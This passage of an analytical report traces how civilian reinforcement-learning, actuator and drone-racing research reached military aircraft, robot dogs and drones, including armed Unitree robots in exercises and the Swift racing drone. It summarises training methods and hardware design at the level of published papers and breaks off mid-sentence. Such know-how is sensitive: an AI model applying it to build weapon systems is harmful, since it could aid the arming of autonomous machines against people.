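| System | Description | Source | Stage reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron's Falco | End-to-end reinforcement learning | Host | Simulator, 2020 |
| Lockheed's PHANG-MAN | Hierarchical reinforcement learning | Pope and colleagues | Simulator, 2020 |
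| X-62A in dogfights | Machine learning | Kohler | Test flights from 2023 |
| X-62A with heat sensor | AI agents | D'Urso | Test flights, April 2026 |
| F-16 with VENOM kit | AI agent | DARPA | Test flights, mid-2026 |
| CCA | Mission autonomy | D'Urso | Aircraft in production |

The X-62A agents of 2022 and 2023 very likely used RL in some form. DARPA presents them as the continuation of the agents that flew simulated F-16s, and PhysicsAI, EpiSci and APL had all taken part in AlphaDogfight. The case for RL in the CCA is much weaker, because its software has to satisfy people responsible for safety and procurement, who may prefer rules they can inspect, perhaps with learned components for particular tasks.

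### Chinese research

Chinese researchers were publishing on the same problem before the AlphaDogfight final. Pope and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Yang and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which has long-standing ties to China's arms industry. Yang's team used a deep Q-network, the type of algorithm DeepMind had developed for Atari games, to choose from a set of manoeuvres in a purpose-built 3-D simulator. In a 2021 paper, Sun and colleagues used self-play and a two-level design in which the agent first selects a manoeuvre and then adjusts how to fly it. Pope and colleagues also cite a 2020 paper by Kong and colleagues that deals with errors in the aircraft's observations, a difficulty that AlphaDogfight left out.

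These papers show that the civilian algorithms reached Chinese air-combat researchers at about the same time as American ones, and by the same public route. They don't show what Chinese aircraft can do. Choosing from a menu of manoeuvres in a simple simulator is very different from flying a jet, and it took several organisations years of further work to get from even Lockheed's much more realistic simulation to dogfights between real aircraft. But the lack of published Chinese flight tests is also poor evidence that none took place, because American officials withheld the results of their own flights and there is no reason to expect more openness from China.

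### How the civilian work got there

Civilian research reached AlphaDogfight mostly through publications and code. Lockheed reports in its paper that it used soft actor-critic, a training set-up similar to DeepMind's Ape-X, and PyTorch, an open-source library that came from Facebook. APL's simulator relied on JSBSim, the Gym interface and an open-source program for displaying the globe. This is stronger evidence of transfer than a shared method, because the military contractors themselves say what they reused.

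Some members of Lockheed's team brought expertise from civilian work. Jaime Ide had worked on brain imaging at Yale, and Kevin Alcedo had written measurement algorithms for the media company NBC Universal. Adrian Pope and Lee Ritholtz later left Lockheed and took what they had learned to Primordial Labs, an autonomy company they founded.

Takeovers contributed much less. When Shield AI bought Heron, one defence company acquired another. A Johns Hopkins APL press release calls Heron a defence contractor, and the company already had a small subcontract on Skyborg, an Air Force project for autonomous drones, although DeMay and colleagues stress that it was not a traditional Defense Department partner. Most of the other contestants also worked for the military, and Georgia Tech Research Institute, though part of a university, does a great deal of defence research.

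The military funded the work throughout. DARPA sponsored the contest and Lockheed's research, and Javorsek, who managed the programme, is one of the paper's ten authors. The Pentagon set the problem and paid contractors to solve it with tools that were already public, rather than waiting for civilians to build a dogfighting program it could adopt.

The time those tools saved is hard to measure. DeMay and colleagues credit open-source software with letting them build the simulator in time, a rare direct statement that borrowed tools made a difference. APL could presumably have written its own link between JSBSim and a learning program, so the Bath package probably saved months at most. No single algorithm was indispensable either, since Lockheed could have tried PPO instead of soft actor-critic. But the contestants did need the civilian literature as a whole. Without a decade of public work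 on deep RL, they would have had to invent the methods that both finalists depended on, and the contest, which lasted less than a year, would have been far too short for that.

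## Legged robots: from funded laboratories to armed exercises

Most of the AlphaDogfight contestants already worked for the Pentagon. Legged robots reached armed forces by a longer path, from military-funded university research, through the cheap commercial robots of Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, China, to American and Chinese military exercises. Martina reconstructed much of this path from interviews with three researchers who worked on the project and a former defence official. An MIT master's thesis from 2018 adds engineering details.

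### The Army alliance and a $300 actuator

The US Army funded the Robotics Collaborative Technology Alliance from 2010 to 2020. Its members included the University of Pennsylvania, MIT, Boston Dynamics and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The leading commercial partner was General Dynamics Land Systems, which builds the Abrams tank. DARPA had also paid for work on legged robots at MIT's Biomimetic Robotics Lab.

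In 2016 a Penn group that included Gavin Kenneally removed a robot's heavy central gearbox and put motors in its legs, which helped it sense and respond to the ground better. The group's small robot Minitaur had no gears. MIT's larger Cheetah robots used light gearing and custom-made motors, which performed very well but were expensive.

Ben Katz, a student in the MIT lab, wanted the same performance for much less money. In *Low cost, high performance actuators for dynamic robots*, Katz (2016) pointed out that the market for model aircraft and drones had produced very cheap, powerful motors that roboticists had mostly ignored. Two years later, *A Low Cost Modular Actuator for Dynamic Robots* (Katz, 2018) described a finished actuator built around one of them, a large-drone motor that was mass-produced overseas and cost $60 to $90. The actuator used stock gears and replaced bearings that cost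 more than $100 with ordinary ones that cost a few dollars each.

In 2019 the lab presented Mini Cheetah, a small four-legged robot with twelve actuators. The parts for each actuator cost about $300, between a tenth and a hundredth of the cost of an actuator in the larger Cheetah robots. The hardware for the whole robot cost less than a single actuator in its predecessor. Mini Cheetah could do a backflip from a standing start, which Katz believed no four-legged robot had done before.

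The lab had no military reason for building it. Testing new walking software breaks robots, and a later MIT thesis, *Design of a high torque density modular actuator for dynamic robots*, explains that Mini Cheetah had the same actuator in every joint so that students could repair it quickly. It is unclear how much military money went into this motor. The lab belonged to the consortium that military programmes financed, but Katz names no funding agency in his acknowledgements.

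### Why low gearing suits a leg

Small electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, while a leg needs a lot of torque at low speed. The common remedy is a gearbox with a high ratio, up to 200:1. That suits a factory arm, which moves through empty space along a known path. A leg hits the ground several times a second, often not quite where the controller expected. A simplified equation for the torque that reaches the leg shows what the gearing does:

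$$\tau_{\text{leg}} \approx n\,k_t\,i \;-\; n^2 J\,\alpha \;-\; \tau_{\text{friction}}$$

Here $n$ is the gear ratio, $k_t$ is the torque the motor produces per amp, $i$ is the current, $J$ is the inertia of the rotor (the motor's spinning part), and $\alpha$ is the angular acceleration of the joint. The term $n\,k_t\,i$ is the motor's torque after the gears multiply it. The term $n^2 J\,\alpha$ is the part of that torque that accelerates the rotor, and friction reduces what remains.

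The motor's electronics already measure the current. If the rotor and friction terms are small, the robot can use that measurement to tell how hard the leg is pushing on the ground, without a separate force sensor. Small rotor and friction terms also make the joint backdrivable, which means that a push on the leg can turn the motor. When a foot lands on a stone, the leg can therefore give a little, as a human knee does.

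The inertia that a motor's rotor adds at the leg joint grows with the square of the gear ratio. Katz's rotor has an inertia of 0.000072 kg m². His 6:1 gearing multiplies that by 36, to about 0.0026 kg m². With the same rotor, 100:1 gearing would multiply it by 10,000, to 0.72 kg m². That would be like bolting a heavy flywheel to the knee, and each landing would have to spin it up before the leg could yield. A designer who chose 100:1 would also pick a smaller rotor, so real machines differ by less. The robot also has very little time to correct a bad landing. When MIT's Cheetah 2 runs at 6 metres per second, each foot touches the ground for about 80 milliseconds.

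Low gearing requires a stronger motor. Katz's actuator delivers up to 17 newton metres, so at 6:1 the motor has to produce nearly 3, whereas at 100:1 it would need only 0.17. This is why cheap drone motors, which are unusually strong for their weight, made such a difference. *Quadruped State of The Market* (Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli, 2025), a survey for the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the gears in this design wear quickly and develop play, and that the motors get heavy as the robot gets bigger. Unitree's industrial B2 needs motors more than three times the weight of those in its small Go2.

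### Copies on AliExpress, and Unitree

An appendix to Katz's 2018 thesis covers the code and design files. He had also redesigned the actuator's housing so that cheap machine shops with loose tolerances could make it. This made the actuator unusually easy to copy, and within six months Katz found Chinese companies selling copies on AliExpress. He had decided not to manufacture it himself because he thought nobody would buy it.

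Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, cited MIT's work on the earlier Cheetah robots in his 2016 master's thesis at Shanghai University, called it "pioneering", and set out similar principles. He also cited Kenneally's Army-funded paper and listed "defense, security, family and education" as possible uses for his findings. He founded Unitree that year, after two months at the drone maker DJI, and released a robot dog in 2017.

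Wang's thesis and first product both came before Katz's 2018 thesis, so Unitree cannot have started from Mini Cheetah. Wang had already taken his general approach from older American papers. But Mini Cheetah could have given him the small, cheap layout of the later Go series, which made the company well known. Katz told Martina that the Go dimensions were almost identical to Mini Cheetah's "to the millimeter". João Ramos, who worked in the same MIT lab, also says Unitree copied the shape, structure and design, but he gives the company full credit for turning the design into a product that could be mass-produced.

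Unitree says on its website that it "independently developed" its motors, gearboxes, controllers and some of its sensors. This could be true without contradicting Katz or Ramos, because engineers can design every part themselves and still follow a published layout. Knuhtsen and colleagues liken Unitree's actuators to those of MIT's Cheetah 3 and say their gear ratios are often below 10:1. Katz's comparison comes from a remark to a reporter, but anyone could check it by measuring a Go1 against Mini Cheetah's published dimensions. Unitree did nothing improper by using the research, because the alliance's members published it for others to build on.

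### Teaching a robot to walk

A program worked out the joint torques for Mini Cheetah's backflip in advance, using a simplified two-dimensional model of the robot and no machine learning. Learned walking comes from a partly separate group of researchers, many of them at ETH Zurich, Google, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley.

Some early work used Minitaur, a Penn robot with an Army connection. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues trained walking policies on the physical robot. Their algorithm rewarded randomness, an idea Lockheed Martin also used two years later for its dogfighting agent. Training took only a modest number of trials, though even that many wears out a robot.

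Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, moved the training into simulation. Their robot, ANYmal, has a shock-absorbing spring in each joint, and nobody had managed to model those joints accurately enough by hand. The team first measured the robot's physical properties and estimated the possible error in each measurement. It then recorded the real joints in motion and trained a small neural network, the "actuator net", to predict the torque each command would produce. Next, it trained a walking policy in a simulator that used ordinary physics for the limbs and the actuator net for the joints. Finally, it copied the policy onto the real robot.

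The simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time on one personal computer with one graphics card, and no training session took longer than eleven hours. On the real ANYmal, the learned policy missed the commanded speed by an average of 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller. (The text puts the existing controller's error 95 percent higher, but these figures give about 60 percent.) The learned policy also used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with the existing controller's 97, and broke ANYmal's speed record by 25 percent.

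The reduction in labour may matter even more than the improvement in performance. Hwangbo and colleagues note that highly trained engineers spend months building and tuning a conventional controller for each new robot, and sometimes for each new manoeuvre. With RL, the team could change the reward and train again overnight. The finished network takes 25 microseconds per decision and uses about 0.1 percent of ANYmal's onboard computing capacity, leaving the rest for cameras, maps or other software a user wants to run.

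Two years later, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cut the training time from hours to minutes. They used the simulator Isaac Gym, which saved the time that older systems lost copying data between the main processor and the graphics card. Their training cycle goes like this:

1. The program places about 4,000 copies of the robot on a simulated landscape of eight-metre tiles, with flat ground, slopes, rough patches, stairs and obstacles.
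2. Each copy observes its own motion, the direction of gravity, its joint positions and 108 measurements of the ground around it. The policy returns a target position for every joint.
3. The simulator moves every copy forward by a fiftieth of a second and scores it on nine reward terms, such as keeping to the commanded speed and avoiding collisions.
4. After about 25 such steps, the program pools the results and updates the policy with PPO.
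5. A copy that walks off the edge of its tile starts on harder ground next time. One that covers less than half the distance it should have goes back to easier ground.

Over 1,500 policy updates, the robots progress from 5-centimetre to 20-centimetre steps and from flat ground to 25-degree slopes. Rudin and colleagues also use domain randomisation, varying the friction, adding sensor noise and pushing the robots every ten seconds.

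More robots don't always help. The amount of data behind each update is

$$B = n_{\text{robots}} \times n_{\text{steps}}$$

With 4,000 robots and 25 steps, $B$ is 100,000. With 16,000 robots, the same amount of data would leave each one only about six steps, or an eighth of a second, which is too short to judge whether a stride worked. Performance dropped sharply when the team used that many robots. With 4,000 robots, 1,500 updates contain 150 million steps, which would take a single robot about 35 days. The program completed them in about 20 minutes on one workstation graphics card. Earlier learned controllers for rough ground had taken between 12 and 120 hours to train.

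Rudin and colleagues published their code. They used it to train a simulated Unitree A1 as well as ANYmal, so the method fitted Unitree's hardware from the start. Unitree's robots then became the usual choice for this research, partly because of their price and partly because users can command the motors directly, which researchers need to do to replace the factory's walking software with their own. Boston Dynamics charges an annual fee for that access on its robot dog Spot, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues.

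### Have armies adopted learned walking?

Researchers still routinely use these methods. *Robot dog can climb stairs, navigate a forest and bound over logs* (Hughes-Castleberry, July 2026) describes a robot that learned through RL to adapt to different ground using two existing gaits. *SOMA* (October 2026), a paper on a quadruped that handles stacks of objects, cites Rudin and colleagues and a new training framework for graphics cards.

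There is much less evidence of military adoption. The U.S. Army agreed to buy Unitree robots, at least one for research at an Army laboratory, though Martina could not confirm whether it completed a 2023 purchase of two Go2s. The Wire China also mentions several federally funded studies that aimed to make Unitree robots more autonomous and agile. That funding may not have come from the military, and laboratory experiments do not show that soldiers use the robots.

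*From dance floor to war* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other records about humanoid robots. The review found that Chinese military institutions were trying to acquire humanoids and the technology to train them, with a focus on perception, manipulation and training data. In August 2026, two days after a robot sports event in Beijing, the official newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) called on researchers to move such technology from laboratories to training grounds faster. A 2025 study from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on a building with six robots, some of which could be quadrupeds, using equipment that the researchers expected within five to ten years. These sources show strong interest, but they don't identify a unit that has trained a robot to walk with the methods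 from Zurich.

Accounts of the armed exercises also leave unclear whether a learned policy or a conventional controller moved the robots' legs. An army that buys a finished robot gets whatever walking software the maker has installed, so it could be using learned locomotion without employing anyone who knows how to train a policy. Outsiders would have no way to tell.

### Rifles, rockets and robot wolves

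In an early test, US Marines mounted a rocket launcher on a Unitree Go1 in September 2023, though Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and security risks, dates the test to November. China's best-known demonstration came in May 2024 at Golden Dragon, an exercise with Cambodia. Majumdar's *PLA demonstrates robotic dogs for reconnaissance, combat* reports that the PLA brought one robot of about 15 kilograms for scouting and one of about 50 kilograms that could also strike targets. Kharon identified the robots in the state television footage as Unitree B1s, and Martina likewise describes a modified B1 firing a mounted assault rifle.

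The evidence that the smaller Go2 has been armed is less consistent. In April 2025 the PLA released a video titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come". Kharon writes that the robot with the rifle carried a Go2 logo, while Martina reports only that Go2s appeared beside Chinese troops. A close-up of a logo doesn't prove that the same robot fired the shots in the video, so the B1 is the better-supported example of an armed Unitree robot.

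In July 2025 a vocational college in Chongqing demonstrated two armed Unitree robots, one with a rifle and one that launched a rocket across an athletics field. Students and teachers had prepared the demonstration with a military training team. The college's involvement suggests that attaching a weapon to a commercial robot takes no great expertise, at least for a short-range display on level ground.

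China also has purpose-built military quadrupeds, often called "robot wolves". Another company's wolves appeared in coverage of mock beach landings in October 2025. Younten (2026), in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, lists exercises near the Indian border between 2024 and 2026. In a March 2025 drill in Xinjiang, an armed Robot Wolf did the shooting while modified Unitree Go2s carried supplies and scouted. If that division of labour is typical, Unitree matters to the PLA more for cheap carriers and cameras than for gun platforms. However, Younten's model names are sometimes inconsistent. For a supply exercise in January 2025, the list names the Go2, but the text says the larger "B1-class" carried 25 to 40 kilograms.

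The 2026 reports of an armed AS2-W, a Unitree robot with wheels on its legs, are weaker still. TechRadar's *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'* places an armed version at Steppe Partner 2026, a Chinese–Mongolian exercise. The official accounts confirm armed robots but do not name the maker. The army newspaper's *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联合训练见闻* (杜 and 王, 2026) describes drones and ground-based robot wolves giving covering fire to a sniper team on June 6. CGTN's *Chinese troops showcase unmanned systems in joint drills with Mongolia* (2026) mentions armed "robotic wolves", while the defence ministry briefing *中蒙“草原伙伴-2026”陆军联训提升联合遂行任务能力* (杜, 孙 and colleagues, 2026) mentions only unmanned equipment.

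TechRadar's headline wrongly places the exercise in Mongolia instead of China's Inner Mongolia region. It also describes the robot as Nvidia-powered, which Unitree has not confirmed, according to the article. The identification of the robot as Unitree's AS2-W is unconfirmed too, but it would matter a good deal if true. Unitree unveiled the AS2-W publicly only after the exercise, so a PLA unit that already had one would probably have got it through some arrangement with the company.

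Here are the main appearances where somebody has named or guessed the model:

| Date | Event | Robot | Role | Who identifies it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2023 | US Marine exercise | Unitree Go1 | Rocket launcher | Martina |
| May 2024 | Golden Dragon, Cambodia | Unitree B1 | Mounted rifle | Kharon |
| March 2025 | Drill in Xinjiang | Unitree Go2, Robot Wolf | Supply and scouting; rifle | Younten |
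| April 2025 | PLA video | Unitree Go2 | Beside troops, possibly armed | Kharon |
| June 2026 | Steppe Partner, Inner Mongolia | Unitree AS2-W (unconfirmed) | Covering fire | TechRadar |

Other armed forces have similar machines. In early 2026, at least five quadrupeds helped Emirati and Azerbaijani soldiers clear buildings in an exercise near Abu Dhabi, and Janes thought they looked identical to Unitree's B2. According to Younten, India sent about 100 robot dogs to its high-altitude borders in 2024 for surveillance and supply.

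The main American military model is the Vision 60 from Ghost Robotics, the company Kenneally founded. Ghost's first customer was the Navy command that oversees the SEALs. The company has shipped about 1,000 of the robots, mostly to military and government buyers who use them for surveillance and search in harsh environments. *China also introduced a robot dog with a machine gun*, an article on the Ukrainian technology site hi-tech.ua, says Marine special operations forces had rifle-armed Vision 60s, but it is a weak source for such a claim.

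### How the PLA may have got its Unitree robots

Unitree says it designs its products for civilian use and does no business with military-affiliated parties. It also signed a pledge in 2022 not to arm its robots. Kharon could not establish how the PLA obtained the Unitree robots shown in PLA videos, but found a plausible channel in Chinese procurement records. At least eight universities that bought Unitree products hold licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. Another customer, North University of China, said in 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology".

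Younten makes the stronger claim that Unitree "confirmed" supplying PLA formations through such universities. That contradicts the company's public statements, and Kharon's records show sales to universities rather than deliveries to troops. The PLA may not have needed a special channel, because anyone, including an army, can buy Unitree's cheapest robot on Amazon.

### Who steers and who fires

A person fired the Marines' rocket launcher remotely. Chinese state media said that an operator controlled the smaller robot as it scouted the streets at Golden Dragon, and also that the robot could plan routes, avoid obstacles and approach targets by itself. These statements are compatible because the first describes what happened and the second describes what the robot can supposedly do. The abilities in the second statement all concern movement. None of these accounts describes a robot that chose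 a target and fired without a person.

Headlines often make armed quadrupeds sound more autonomous than the evidence suggests. Army Recognition's *WDS 2026* calls a Chinese quadruped with four anti-tank missiles "autonomous", though the company's representatives at the arms fair described it as remotely operated. Younten warns of "deterrence through autonomous capability" but also describes PLA doctrine as preferring augmentation to autonomy, with unmanned systems supporting human decisions. The exercises fit this account of doctrine much better than the warning. In October 2025, Knuhtsen and colleagues judged that Unitree's own software probably went little beyond remote control and pre-programmed actions. A buyer could add more autonomous functions, and Chinese military writers have discussed how a robot might get permission to fire on a living target after a human has verified the target.

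Almost all of this evidence comes from exercises, in which an armed force chooses the ground, the weather and the footage, and Chinese state media have reason to leave out failures. China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) presents "robot warriors" in a short clip without naming a model or giving any result. Younten cites a finding that many PLA units lack the confidence and skill to use autonomous systems in real operations. The robots' batteries reportedly last less than five hours. Legged robots have hardly been tested in combat compared with small drones. The Wire China reports that robot dogs have begun to appear on the battlefield in Ukraine, but Martina said in August 2026 that walking robots were not yet widely deployed in war.

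### Open papers or cheap factories?

A Chinese company came to dominate a technology that the US military had paid for. One explanation is that open publication gave a rival the design. Another is that many people had the design, and who could sell it depended on manufacturing, suppliers and capital.

Wang's citations and the copies on AliExpress are good evidence for the publication account. The copies are especially strong evidence because, with the thesis available, manufacturers with no known part in the research needed at most six months to make them. Publication must have saved them a lot of work.

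But Kenneally knew at least as much as anyone who read the papers. He had helped do the research, he had the practical experience that papers leave out, and he had a military customer from the beginning. Knowing the design was still not enough to put his company, Ghost Robotics, ahead. It has shipped about 1,000 Vision 60s in total, while Unitree sold more than 18,000 quadrupeds in 2025 alone.

The comparison is imperfect because Ghost builds rugged machines for governments, while much of Unitree's volume comes from small robots for laboratories and consumers. Ghost's Vision 60, at upwards of $165,000, doesn't compete with Unitree's cheapest Go2, at about $1,600. Unitree's larger B series is a fairer match. It lists below $100,000 in the United States, at least about 40 percent less than the Vision 60, which is still a large difference for a buyer who expects to lose robots.

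Unitree's cost advantage comes partly from its suppliers. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that actuators make up 50 to 70 percent of the cost of a quadruped's parts. The companies that make motors, gears and magnets cluster near Unitree's base. Unitree pays a few hundred dollars for a laser scanner, while a Western one can cost close to $2,000. Ghost moved its motor supply from China to South Korea about two years ago and still has trouble avoiding Chinese magnets and some metal parts. *China is exploring humanoid robots for war* (Walia, 2026) similarly attributes China's advantage in humanoids to its ability to combine motors, gears, sensors, software and factories in one industrial system.

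The role of capital is harder to judge. Martina lists subsidies and a tolerance for heavy losses among the strengths of Chinese manufacturing in general. Knuhtsen and colleagues calculate that Unitree makes high margins even on its cheap robots, so its low prices no longer seem to depend on taking losses. Public money may have mattered most at the beginning, when Unitree might not have survived without it. According to a government document that Kharon reviewed, emergency funding "brought it back to life" in 2017, when the company was close to collapse.

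Three publications that support the manufacturing account rely partly on one analyst, Reyk Knuhtsen. He co-wrote the SemiAnalysis survey, and both Martina and The Wire China quote him on the subject. But Jaret Riddick, who oversaw the alliance for the Army, independently reached much the same view. He says the project did kick-start an American quadruped industry, but that without support for large-scale production, Unitree "just kind of consumed that space".

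Publication helps to explain why Unitree could start from a good design in 2016, and manufacturing explains how it sold 18,000 robots in a year. Manufacturing at that scale probably matters more for military purposes, because the appeal of a robot dog is that it is expendable. Since other kinds of actuator also work, China would very likely have had robot dogs without the MIT and Penn papers, though later or at a higher price. Nobody has estimated how long the delay would have been.

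None of the American robotics researchers Martina interviewed thought the Army should have kept the work secret. They wanted the government to help companies turn research into products faster. Academics have an interest in being allowed to publish, so their view should be discounted a little. Kenneally has the opposite incentive because he competes with Unitree, but he too directs his complaint at China's "coordinated national strategy".

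Secrecy would also have had to start with the older Cheetah papers, because Wang had already read them and had a product on sale by the time Katz published his thesis. Restricting Mini Cheetah alone would at best have slowed the Go series. Secrecy would have hurt American laboratories too. Katz says robotics "has advanced a lot because of the availability of actuators", and Alex Robey, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, told The Wire China that no American robot dog was within an ordinary academic lab's budget. The Army, which had helped pay for the original research, later requested a waiver to buy the Chinese version for its own laboratory.

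## Small drones: racing research and open flight software

Small drones are used in combat every day in Ukraine, while robot dogs have appeared mostly in exercises, so there is more evidence about which civilian work the drones rely on. Two kinds of work could have contributed. University laboratories have used reinforcement learning to train drones to race champion pilots, which is some of the most advanced research on flying robots. Hobbyists and volunteers have spent nearly twenty years improving free software that keeps an ordinary drone level and on course.

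### How Swift flies

Drone racers fly by first-person view (FPV), wearing headsets that show live video from a camera on the drone. Their quadcopters (drones with four rotors) reach more than 100 kilometres per hour on courses marked by square gates. Ukrainian and Russian soldiers steer small explosive drones into targets in much the same way.

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous racing drone built at the University of Zurich with researchers from Intel. Earlier autonomous drones that came close to expert pilots got their position from motion-capture cameras around the room. Swift uses only an onboard camera, motion sensors and a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson TX2.

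Swift estimates its position in two ways. One program tracks visual features from image to image and combines them with the motion sensors' readings. It updates 100 times a second, but its small errors add up quickly at racing speed. The second method uses a neural network to detect the corners of gates. Swift has a map of the course, so it can calculate its position from how a gate appears in the image. A Kalman filter, a standard method for merging uncertain measurements, uses these calculated positions to correct the first program's errors.

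The policy receives 31 numbers, which describe the drone's estimated motion, the corners of the next gate and the previous action. It returns four: the total thrust and the speed of rotation around each of three axes. Human pilots command the same four quantities with their control sticks. The network is tiny, with about 21,000 adjustable numbers. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \lambda_1 (d_{t-1} - d_t) + \lambda_2\, e^{\lambda_3 \delta^4} + r_t^{\text{cmd}} - r_t^{\text{crash}}$$

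Here $d_t$ is the distance to the centre of the next gate, $\delta$ is the angle between the camera's line of sight and the gate, and the $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. The first term rewards progress toward the gate. The second is largest when the camera points straight at the gate, and is included because seeing the gate improves the position estimate. The third encourages smooth control, and the last subtracts 5 points for a crash, which also ends the attempt.

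The reward formula has no term for speed. A drone that closes a ten-metre gap in one second earns the same progress reward as one that takes two. But each attempt lasts at most 1,500 steps, so the faster drone has time to pass more gates and collect more reward.

Training with PPO on 100 simulated drones took 50 minutes on a workstation with a gaming graphics card. The team then flew the policy on the real course for about 50 seconds, using motion capture to measure the errors in Swift's position estimates and in the simulator's physics. They added models of both kinds of error to the simulator and trained the policy further.

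In simulated tests with realistic errors, three other methods, including one that used domain randomisation, failed to finish a single lap. Kaufmann and colleagues admit that the comparison was not entirely fair, because those methods lacked Swift's real-world data. The other methods improved when given the same data on sensor errors, but only Swift completed the whole track reliably.

### Fifteen wins in 25 races

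Swift raced three champions on a 75-metre course that a professional pilot had designed. The pilots had a week to practise, and the first drone to complete three laps won. Swift beat Alex Vanover in 5 races out of 9, Thomas Bitmatta in 4 out of 7 and Marvin Schaepper in 6 out of 9. It also set the fastest time, half a second ahead of Vanover's best.

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races show that it was roughly as good as the champions but not that it was better, because an evenly matched opponent would win at least that many about one time in five. The lap times are stronger evidence of its speed. Only two of its ten losses came from being slower, and in the other eight it hit a gate or the other drone.

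Part of Swift's advantage was its quick reactions. It took 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into an action, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often as Swift's.

Swift's limitations matter more for military use. Swift had the location of every gate in advance, and the team had measured its errors on the same course. A change in lighting could make its perception fail. It was not trained to recover from a crash, and it did not take its opponent into account. Flying a drone through an unfamiliar town would require replacing much of the perception system and finding another way to collect the data for the final round of training.

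*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) reports that the same three pilots had also raced a Zurich policy in June 2022. That policy was faster than all of them, but it got near-perfect position data from motion capture. Swift's main advance was therefore coping with poor information, which a military drone would also need to do.

### The races of 2025 and 2026

Autonomous racing improved quickly. Pressman's *First Ever Pro Drone Race Gave an A.I.-Piloted Aircraft the $1 Million* (2019) reports that the winning drone, from MAVLab at Delft University of Technology, still couldn't beat a human pilot. Gulf News' *AI drone beats human pilot in Abu Dhabi’s $1 million prize* reports that in April 2025 MAVLab won three of the four competitions at a race in Abu Dhabi with 14 teams and $1 million in prizes, and that its AI drone beat human pilots. *MonoRace* (2026) presents a racing system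 that uses a single camera.

The human pilot won the next season's final in January 2026. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) describes a best-of-nine match between the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim and a drone from TII Racing, the team of Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. The score was 4–4 when the drone hit a gate in the deciding race and could not recover, according to AM 920 The Answer's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight*. Half of Swift's crashes were also into gates.

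*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses one of Swift's weaknesses by training policies to race among other drones. The best lap flown by a trained policy took 5.10 seconds, against 5.19 for a champion-level pilot who knew the course and had practiced for two hours before the recorded trials. The gap is less than 2 percent, so the best drones and best humans seem to be about equally fast. Humans still appear to recover better when something goes wrong.

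Researchers are also reducing the need for special arenas. *On Your Own* (2025), from the Technology Innovation Institute, is about drone racing in places without motion capture, and the team released flight data from professional-level human pilots. Both make the work easier for others to reuse for any purpose.

### Sponsors and defence ties

The Abu Dhabi league belongs to the emirate's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body that runs the drone contest with the Drone Champions League, a commercial racing organisation. The council also owns the institute behind TII Racing, one of the strongest competitors.

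Other sponsors are arms companies. Swissinfo's *Swiss researchers warn about autonomous weapons* reports that Professor Scaramuzza, who leads the Zurich laboratory, took part in a race organised by Lockheed Martin. In 2026 the American defence company Anduril started its own contest, the AI Grand Prix. It offers "$500,000 and a job at Anduril", according to an announcement quoted in Defence Connect's *Anduril makes global challenge with fully autonomous drone racing tournament*. All teams fly identical drones from Neros Technologies and compete only on software.

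The AI Grand Prix began with a virtual round, and a physical qualifier was planned for September in California, according to its website. The Drone Champions League, which also helps to run the Abu Dhabi races, announced a November final in Columbus, Ohio, near a large factory that Anduril is building. A job offer is the clearest link between racing and weapons in any of these contests, because it lets a military company hire the person who knows how the winning software works.

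Public money supported the Zurich laboratory too. Scaramuzza led the EU-funded AGILEFLIGHT project, according to the European Science-Media Hub's *A scientist’s opinion* (2023). DARPA also funded his work on drones between 2015 and 2018. He told Swissinfo's *Swiss army uses drone technology. Should we worry?* that those projects were unclassified and their results public. He called such grants "innovation accelerators" and said the advances would have come without them, but more slowly. Grant recipients rarely say what would have happened without the money, though he didn't estimate how long the delay would have been.

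### What the Zurich researchers say about military use

The University of Zurich's *UZH Robotics Research Leads the Way* lists environmental monitoring and rescue as possible uses for Swift. Scaramuzza has also spoken about military uses. In November 2021, he and seven other researchers in Switzerland asked the country's foreign minister to ensure that algorithms never decide whether a person lives or dies.

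A later promotional video from the Israeli arms company Elbit Systems showed Lanius, a small explosive drone that finds its way through gaps in buildings and recognises people, though a human still has to approve the attack. Scaramuzza told Swissinfo in January 2023 that he and his team "were shocked" by it. His own group had published a video of a drone darting through a forest and in through a window. "They use similar algorithms," he said of Elbit. He condemned any military application of his technology and said that his laboratory had no contact with the company.

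The *Nature* paper on Swift came out seven months after that interview, so Elbit cannot have drawn on it, though it could have used the laboratory's earlier publications. Scaramuzza accepts that indirect links exist, since anyone can read most academic papers and staff sometimes move to arms companies. But similar algorithms are weak evidence of transfer, and nobody has identified any Zurich code in Lanius or any former student who worked on it.

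He also said in 2023 that AI-guided drones were still too inaccurate for war. Ukraine now widely uses drones that steer themselves into a target at the end of a flight, so his judgement now looks wrong for those. It may still hold for a drone that races through a building without help.

### What a flight controller does

A quadcopter can't glide or balance by itself. If one rotor pushes slightly harder than the others, the aircraft tips over within moments. A flight controller is the small computer that prevents this. Many times a second it reads the motion sensors, compares the drone's actual rotation with the rotation the pilot wants, and adjusts the four motors. A common method is called proportional–integral–derivative control, or PID. For each axis it computes a correction

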